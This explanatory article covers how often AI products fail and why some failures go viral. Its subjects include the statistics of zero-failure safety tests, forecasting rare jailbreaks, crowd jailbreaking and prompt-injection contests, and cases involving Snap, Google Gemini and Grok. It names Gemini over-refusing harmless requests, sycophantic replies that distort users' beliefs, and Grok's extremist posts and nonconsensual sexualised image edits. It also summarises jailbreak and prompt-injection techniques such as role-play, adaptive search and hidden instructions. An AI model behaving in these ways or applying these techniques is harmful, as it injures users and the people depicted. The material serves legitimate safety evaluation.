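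Snap released its Snapchat chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers in early 2023. Six weeks later it reported that only 0.01% of replies were "non-conforming", which it defined as any text with references to violence, sexually explicit terms, illicit drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other subjects. This definition depends more on the words in a reply than on whether the reply is harmful. Snap's example of a common violation was the chatbot repeating a user's inappropriate words.

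Then Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023), which announced that My AI was opening to all Snapchat users, reported that 99.5% of its replies conformed to the community guidelines. The remaining 0.5% is 50 times the 0.01% in Snap's earlier post. Neither post explains the difference. A Snap representative told Business Insider that the 99.5% came from "our most recent analysis", which is also how Snap had described the source of the 0.01%.

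The guidelines may forbid much that wasn't on Snap's list, although that list was long. Snap may also have used different samples or graders, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Its posts don't contain enough detail to decide between these explanations, so outsiders can only say that Snap's failure rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, depending on a definition they can't check.

By June 2023, more than 150 million people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages, according to Snap's *Early Insights on My AI*. If each message got one reply, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1 million bad replies, and a rate of 0.5% would mean 50 million. Both rates come from the subscriber period, and the much larger public that used My AI later may have behaved differently.

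One of My AI's most widely shared failures probably wouldn't have counted as non-conforming. Fortune (2023) described screenshots, viewed more than a million times, in which the chatbot said it didn't know a user's location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. Many people found this creepy or dishonest, but the exchange included none of the subjects on Snap's list.

Google's figure is the smallest and the easiest to misread. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results. After their embarrassing launch in May 2024, Google reported that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. "Unique" presumably means that Google counted each wording once, however many people typed it. If so, a harmful answer that 100,000 people saw counts the same as one that a single person saw, and the figure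 is not the chance that a given search produces a violation.

The violations were Overviews with "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative" information. In a different part of the post, Google discussed the answers that had made the news, such as the suggestion to use glue to stick cheese to pizza, as odd or inaccurate results. It did not say whether any of them counted as violations. The rate of embarrassing answers is probably far higher than the figure for violations.

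Google also didn't describe how it looked for violations. Having people read many millions of summaries would be very expensive, so Google probably relied on automated checks and complaints, and counted only the violations they caught. Even if the reported rate is accurate, it works out to as many as about 140 violations per billion unique queries. Google was handling billions of queries a day, though not all of them were unique or produced an Overview.

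### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies describe their methods better, but their results are no easier to use in the formula. In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. An AI grader looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude had confirmed a user's self-diagnosis without caveats. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and severe potential to distort actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Anthropic stresses that it measured potential for harm, because it could not see what happened to the users afterwards.

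A thumbs-down button would have missed most of this, because in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. A chatbot that agrees with someone's delusion may do real damage without the user thinking to post a screenshot, so this rate is a poor guide to how often failures go viral.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The formula needs a failure rate, and OpenAI didn't give the rate before or after the update. Its post does give failure rates for deliberately difficult test conversations, but these can't be used in the formula because they don't measure how often the model fails in typical conversations.

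A third source is conversations that users chose to publish. *ShareChat* (2025) studied such conversations from five chatbots and found toxic replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of them, depending on the automated detector. That is hundreds of times Snap's 0.01%, but people don't share a random selection of their chats, and toxicity here includes mere rudeness.

Broadwater shows how much the definition of failure matters when everything else is the same. He sent 90 hazardous prompts to several models, 100 times each, and scored the replies under three definitions. The table gives the results for two small models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

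| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also replies that should have been refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under all three definitions, but its maker would much prefer the last comparison, and OpenAI would prefer the second. An even wider definition could also include any error. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbots, which found errors in 174 (17.4%). The chatbots had to follow the company's policies, and possibly few of their errors were harmful in the sense used here.

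### What a test with no failures rules out

Before a launch there is no public traffic to count, so a company has to estimate the failure rate from tests. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it is at most about 3/n.

The rule follows from the same arithmetic as the formula for viral failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

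Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and explains it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. A model that produces no harmful output on any of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The filter in the invented launch, which failed on 0.1% of attempts, would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time.

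Confirming the low failure rates that matter at a big launch takes much larger tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The product with 100 million users needed a failure chance of 1 in a million per attempt to have only an 18% chance of a viral failure, and showing that would take 3 million clean trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. OpenAI estimates its failure rates in real use from samples of 200,000 or more conversations per model. Even a clean sample of 200,000 would not rule out a rate of up to 1.5 failures per 100,000.

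Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A perfect score on 520 prompts is good evidence about fairly common failures, because a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get one as a model that fails 1% of the time. But the test hardly distinguishes between models that fail rarely. A model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

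The rule also requires independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With families of ten prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

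Published results may not even make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 failures on 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 replies, but counted failures by prompt. In one of the four failures, only about half the replies were bad. Users receive individual replies, but nobody can calculate the failure rate per reply from these figures.

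A count of zero may also mean that the search missed failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before applying the rule. BlenderBot's users, for example, would have reported no problem in most of the conversations where crowdworkers would have found one.

Finally, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, using two automated measures of similarity. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference doesn't invalidate the tests, because they are meant to imitate attacks and the real queries came mostly from ordinary use. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody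 outside the companies can check how closely the test prompts resemble them.

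## Why crowds find prompts that testers miss

A failure rate of 0.1% per attempt is an average over many different prompts, so two filters with the same rate can fail in different ways. One might fail at random, about once in every 1,000 attempts, whatever the prompt. Another might fail every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Testers who send 500 different prompts once each have a 61% chance of seeing no failure with either filter. If they send each prompt ten times, that chance drops below 1% for the first filter but stays at 61% for the second.

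Testers would have to try more prompts to find the ones they miss, and the public tries them. If 100,000 people each spend three minutes trying to break a new chatbot, they spend 5,000 hours in total, about as much as OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-5. Most are less skilled than professional testers, but only one person has to find a prompt that works, and the rest can copy it.

### Elicitation probability

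Most prompts work only some of the time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour when the model answers it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities from a small test to estimate the highest one among the far larger number of prompts that people send after a launch. A jailbreak that looks useless may still work if somebody repeats it enough times, so even a test with no failures contains information about the risk.

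The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts sent.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if people send every prompt once. For prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

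Suppose people send 1,000 prompts, of which one produces a harmful output 20% of the time and the other 999 do so 0.1% of the time. The worst-query risk, which is the rate for the most effective prompt, is 20%. The behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts with a rate above a threshold of 10%, is 1 in 1,000. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful output, is about 71%. It would still be about 63% if all 1,000 prompts had a rate of 0.1%. A product can therefore be likely to produce a harmful output even if nobody has found a prompt that reliably causes one.

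### From a small test to a large launch

The forecast starts by measuring the elicitation probability of every test prompt. Sampling is slow, since a prompt that works once in a million tries needs millions of samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence and calculated the chance that the model would write it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could multiply the probabilities of the words in the sentence without any sampling.

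Next, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for a prompt that works once in a million tries to about 0.4 for one that works half the time.

They then keep only the ten highest scores. Each has a rank, which says how rare such a prompt is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000 of prompts, the second highest the top 2/1,000, and so on. The researchers plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points:

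log(fraction of prompts scoring at least this high) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. The worst of n prompts can be forecast by setting the fraction to 1/n, reading the score off the line and converting it back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, the highest values in large samples from many distributions tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a nearly straight line on this plot, and they call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this shape partly by analogy with how language models improve with longer training.

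Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in a million samples, and the best in 1,000 works once in ten thousand. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the score follows a straight line, −ln p falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts tried | −ln p of the best prompt | Score | How often the best prompt works |
|---|---|---|---|
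| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

A prompt that works 6.5% of the time is a usable jailbreak, since someone who sends it ten times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The testers with 1,000 prompts had seen none that worked nearly that often.

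The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability from passing 100%, however high the score rises. The best prompt's success rate rose a hundredfold between the first two rows, and repeating that increase in each later row would give 1% at 10,000 prompts, 100% at 100,000 and 10,000% at a million.

If the same line holds for prompts rarer than those in the table, it gives the aggregate risk. Sending 1,000 prompts once each has about a 0.13% chance of producing at least one failure, while a million users sending one prompt each have about a 73% chance. About nine-tenths of the expected failures come from the 1 in 1,000 prompts most likely to cause one, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains, on average, only one of those.

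### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten.

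They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. So the method usually gave a fair idea of the risk but sometimes failed badly. Almost all the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

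A forecast that is too low may persuade a company to release an unsafe product. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Going from 100 test prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's error by a factor of nearly five, while the baseline barely improved. When only 100 test prompts were used to forecast the risk across 10,000, the two methods did about equally badly.

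A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a company would want to know. The researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Their forecasts of how often the worst prompt would work were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether that prompt would work more than half the time.

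With a fixed budget, a company can buy a few prompts from an expensive model that writes good attacks, or many from a cheap model that writes worse ones. In one of the paper's examples, the expensive model's prompts were generally better, but the cheap model found the most effective one because it could write ten times as many. The public has roughly the same advantage in numbers over a red team. The paper's forecasts of which model was the better buy were right 63% of the time, not much above the 54% from always picking the more frequent winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

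The conditions of these tests favored the method. A machine wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, and no prompt depended on how the model had answered an earlier one. The forecast prompts were also the same kind as the test prompts, so only their number changed. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, but a popular chatbot gets that many in minutes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and suggest that companies use past conversations or small beta tests to get more realistic prompts. That would help with ordinary use, but past conversations don't include tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

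### Crowds adapt, copy and share

A crowd tries more kinds of prompts as well as more prompts. An Anthropic experiment from just before ChatGPT's release shows how a big test can miss an entire type of attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers paid to make a chatbot behave badly. Anthropic's staff, who had been attacking the models informally, found that asking the model to play a malevolent character also worked, but no such attack appears in the published collection. When ChatGPT came out three months later, role-play was one of the first things people tried.

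About 80% of the nearly 39,000 attempts came from around 50 of the workers, which limited their variety. Some workers reused a template, changing a word or two each time, because Anthropic paid them for each set of conversations. Fitting a line to the ten best of these attacks would probably not have predicted the success of role-play, since the line can only describe more attacks of the kinds already in the sample.

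Members of the public have different incentives from testers, and a few put a great deal of work into jailbreaks without pay. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one jailbreak each, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One of the most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. A company's testers usually have to stop at the release date, but hobbyists can keep working on the finished product for months and draw on each other's discoveries.

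*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests, shows how much it helps to adjust an attack to the model's replies. Attacks with fixed templates, such as codes and standard role-play framings, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. An automated search that tried many variations of an attack and developed the promising ones succeeded 10.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, counting only the attempts that the model answered.

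Those three figures make the models look more alike than they would seem to a user, because Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Over all attempts, the search succeeded about 5% of the time against Fable 5 and 9% against Opus 4.8. Even the lower figure is at least 25 times the rate for fixed templates, so a safety test that replays old jailbreaks would have made both models look nearly unbreakable.

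### Public competitions

Public red-teaming competitions come closest to measuring how a crowd finds harmful prompts, because the organisers record every attempt. The largest recent ones have targeted AI agents, models that can act for a user, for instance by sending email or buying things. A contestant might try to make an agent leak somebody's medical records. The contests show how attacks accumulate and spread, although these failures differ from a chatbot's embarrassing replies.

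A Gray Swan contest in March and April 2025 offered $171,800 in prizes and drew almost 2,000 people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which over 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed on every type of task. Contestants who tried to get prohibited content simply by talking to the model, the most relevant case for chatbots, succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

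The organisers then tried the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per task broke 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. Ten attacks per task broke close to 100% on most models. Nearly all the contestants' attempts had failed, but anyone with a copy of the best attacks could expect to succeed within a few tries.

In a later contest, people attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email or web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly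 which action they had to make the agent take.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so contestants did not run out of attacks that worked. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate, though, because the count includes reuse of old ones. One person used a single template for 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked on nine models and 21 of the 41 tasks. Three of the other four widely effective templates also came from one person each. A company could hire hundreds of testers and still miss such a template if its author wasn't among them.

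Attacks also carried over from one company's model to another's, especially those that had beaten a strong model. The organisers took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. They also tried some of the contest attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, and none worked on Opus 4.5. A jailbreak found on one company's product can therefore work on a competitor's new product before anyone has studied the new product.

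### Whether filters now hold out longer

Some companies' filters now take longer to break on some subjects. The clearest figures concern help with weapons, where companies have made the most effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

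Anthropic recruited people to attack its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content, and has published counts from those attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) defines a serious weakness as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Filter system | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
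|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Checks each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version of the same check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Version designed for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging but rests on few discoveries. If the newest system were as weak as the oldest, with 18.7 serious weaknesses per million attempts, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, so the results aren't fully comparable.

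Results for the third system also depended heavily on who was testing it. In 569,000 attempts, the recruits found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

Companies differ widely in how hard their models are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, compares the cost of reliably getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. This is consistent with the automated search that succeeded against Fable 5 in about 5% of attempts, because that search covered ten categories of harm and counted every harmful reply,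 whereas FAR.AI looked for a reliable way past the filters in a few heavily guarded areas.

Making a model more capable doesn't seem to protect it better by itself. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attacks. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Layered filters can also stop most individuals but still fail against a crowd. In September 2025, 217 people attempted a series of 11 challenges in a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% solved the first challenge, while only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. The last challenge was much harder for any one attacker, but about 74 people still solved it,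 and only one of them would need to post the answer for others to use it.

None of this has visibly delayed the first jailbreak after a launch, which still came within a day for GPT-5. People who want an embarrassing screenshot can choose any subject, and AISI often found models much easier to break on subjects other than biological misuse. People seeking screenshots will tend to succeed first on the subjects where the company has done the least work, so a filter that takes days to break on questions about weapons may not delay the first bad headline.

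## What makes a failure spread

Most harmful outputs never reach anyone but the user who received them. In the invented launch, 1 harmful output in 1,000 went viral, but the real chance must be much lower for a large product. Even the lower of Snap's two failure rates implies that My AI had sent about 1 million bad replies by June 2023. Even if 100 of those had made the news, which is surely too many, the chance would have been only 1 in 10,000.

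The chance that a failure spreads varies enormously. It is higher when the product posts its output in public, when anyone can reproduce the result, and when an ordinary request produced it, so there is no attacker to blame. It is also higher when the failure is novel, has identifiable victims or involves a famous company.

### Why people post failures

A failure in a private chat usually becomes public only if the user posts it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, but many also mentioned the credit they got from others online. One tweeted a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. Another, a former improv performer, said that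 publishing the output and talking to the people who responded were part of the play.

Some of the jailbreakers in the study also worked harder when they expected an audience. Most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, but some occasionally spent a day if they planned to write about it. The researchers had recruited the people who posted most about jailbreaks, so they learned little about those who find a failure and keep it to themselves.

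Posts about jailbreaks attract more jailbreakers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), another interview study, researchers often said they had begun testing models this way because they had seen users get past a chatbot's safeguards and share the conversations.

Several of the people Inie and her colleagues interviewed doubted that the most publicized outputs did the most harm. One thought offensive replies mattered commercially but was less sure they mattered otherwise. The harms interviewees mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking and break-ins to systems that rely on a language model. These are hard to show in a screenshot, unlike a racial slur, which readers understand without explanation.

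News editors then choose among the failures that people post. *What is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2017), a study of British newspapers, lists qualities that get a story published, including bad news, surprise, conflict, celebrities, strong pictures and the likelihood that readers will share it. The study predates ChatGPT, but a story about a chatbot insulting a celebrity would have most of these qualities. A story about slightly wrong medication advice would have fewer of them, even if the chatbot had given that advice to thousands of people.

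### What raises the chance

When an AI product posts publicly, people can see its failures without a user having to share them. One of Inie's interviewees said nobody should care if a private chatbot is rude to the only person who sees it, and that the problem starts when people can trick a bot on social media into abusing others, as happened with Tay. People also have less reason to doubt that an output is genuine when it comes from the product's own account.

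If a result is easy to reproduce, readers can make their own examples and a reporter can check the story quickly. A harmful output also makes the company look worse when the request was ordinary, because the company can't reply that the user worked hard to get it. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who goads a model for twenty turns into writing something toxic probably won't be shocked by the result. They make an exception for private information, which does harm however many turns it takes to extract.

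Failures that harm someone can spread because victims can complain in public, talk to reporters and sue. Some evidence suggests that a failure also needs a company's name attached to spread. The failures at the 2023 DEF CON contest embarrassed no particular company, because the models were anonymous. Novelty also seems to matter. Jailbreaks of ChatGPT made the national press in early 2023, while jailbreaks of GPT-5 two and a half years later mostly interested the security trade press.

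This list comes largely from failures that spread, so the features they share may be just as common among failures that nobody noticed. Unelicited failures are a useful check because they often spread without a jailbreaker to promote them.

### AI Overviews and faked screenshots

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing the Overview about glue on pizza. Another Overview answered "at least one a day" to a question about how many rocks to eat, according to The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*.

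Google blamed the web pages that AI Overviews summarise, rather than fabrication by the model. The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a joke on a discussion forum. Few web pages seriously discuss eating rocks, and the Overview on that topic summarised a satirical article, republished by a geological software company, as if it were advice.

Google had tested AI Overviews with red teaming, samples of typical queries and a share of real search traffic. The typical queries would not have included the one about eating rocks, because practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots went viral. Google also saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, so people probably provoked some of the failures on purpose. Still, this only required typing a silly question into a search engine, which anyone could repeat. The failures spread without a jailbreak or a known victim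 because they were funny and came from the most famous search engine in the world.

Google reported "a very large number" of fake screenshots, including some that showed Overviews giving dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. It said those Overviews had never appeared. The Decoder reported that Google claimed most of the shared screenshots were fake, but Google had not said what proportion were. The Decoder was right, though, that only a neutral investigation could check Google's account.

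Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to do the search themselves. If the same Overview appears, the screenshot is probably genuine, but if not, it may be fake or Google may have fixed the problem. By then Google had made more than a dozen changes, some of which stopped Overviews from appearing for certain queries. Google could presumably check its own records, but outsiders had no way to tell a fake from a failure Google had already fixed.

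Fake AI Overviews are easy to make because an Overview is only text in a box. They are also easier to believe after a real failure. Once Google had really recommended glue on pizza, a fake Overview with bad advice about smoking didn't seem far-fetched. Fakes inflate counts of viral failures but are not evidence about the product, and even a perfect filter would not prevent them.

### Gemini's images of people

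Three months earlier, Google had got into trouble for being too cautious. In February 2024, about three weeks after its chatbot Gemini became able to draw people, users began posting historically absurd pictures it had made. Requests for German soldiers of 1943, for example, produced some Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

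Google meant the tuning to prevent a different embarrassment, since image generators had a reputation for drawing mostly white people unless told otherwise. The failure came from applying this safeguard too broadly, and more of it would have made the failure worse.

These pictures had no identifiable victims. Any user could reproduce them with a short, ordinary request and no jailbreak, and anyone could see at a glance what was wrong. They also appealed to people who already believed that AI companies were politically biased, much as ChatGPT's refusal to use a slur had a year before. Many people will publicise a failure that supports their side of a political argument.

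### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X (formerly Twitter). xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped Grok's account from replying in text.

Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the account's code, which had been live for about 16 hours, roughly as long as Tay had lasted. The change added instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it replied to extremist posts in an extremist tone. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

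Musk explained it slightly differently, saying Grok had been too eager to please its users and too easy to manipulate. The two accounts are compatible, because a bot instructed to match users' tone is easy to manipulate. Some users provoked Grok once they noticed what it would say, so the episode includes both elicited and unelicited failures. The public saw both kinds in the same place, under Grok's name.

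### Grok's image editing

The biggest failure of this kind began that December. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 25 December that X had added a button that let any user have Grok edit any public image on the site. The edited versions could appear as replies to the original. The original poster could not opt out and was not notified. A day later, Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) described the web version, in which the button appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture. Users could also post a request to Grok's account under someone's photograph, and the account would post the result there.

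Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. They didn't need a jailbreak. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that simple, direct requests were enough, and that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post. These failures therefore fall between elicited and unelicited.

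The requests began before the button existed. AI Forensics traces them to the months after August 2025, when xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own site, and found that they increased throughout December. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

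Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis reported by The Guardian. The account averaged nearly 490,000 image posts a day over those nine days, so either the analysis covered only some of the requests or many requests produced several images.

The filter had been failing before the surge. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud), AI Forensics' first report, covered 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 53% showed people in minimal attire. The sample includes the first two days of the surge, so it doesn't cleanly measure what came before. But it suggests that the share of such images was already high and that the main change at New Year was a rise in their number.

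Public posting probably contributed to the growth. A request to Grok's account and the resulting image appeared together, so everyone who saw an image also saw how to make one. The image also appeared under the victim's post, where their followers were likely to see it. Fortune (2026) cited the images' visibility as one reason the problem grew, along with Musk's promotion of Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards.

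### How many of the images were sexualised

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of an AI classifier. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) to be sexualised, and 101 of those to show likely children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that show likely children.

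The sample is big enough for the larger figure, since sampling error alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classifier errors could matter more. CCDH reported that the classifier had an F1 score, which accounts for both false detections and missed ones, of 95%. If it did that well on this sample and all its errors went in one direction, the true total would be between about 2.7 million and 3.3 million.

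The definition of a sexualised image matters most. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. That definition includes Musk's own bikini picture and the jokes that imitated it. CCDH also didn't examine the prompts, so it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, or whether the people in them had agreed.

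Some second-hand accounts omit that last caveat. The title of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) implies that all 3 million showed real people. The OECD's machine-written database entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, goes further and calls them all non-consensual. Many certainly were non-consensual, but nobody has measured how many.

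The New York Times made a separate estimate, which is useful because CCDH and Musk are opponents. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Conger and colleagues at the Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of that month, and another to classify those images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by eye.

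| Estimate | Dates sampled | What it counts | Share of sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% | About 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

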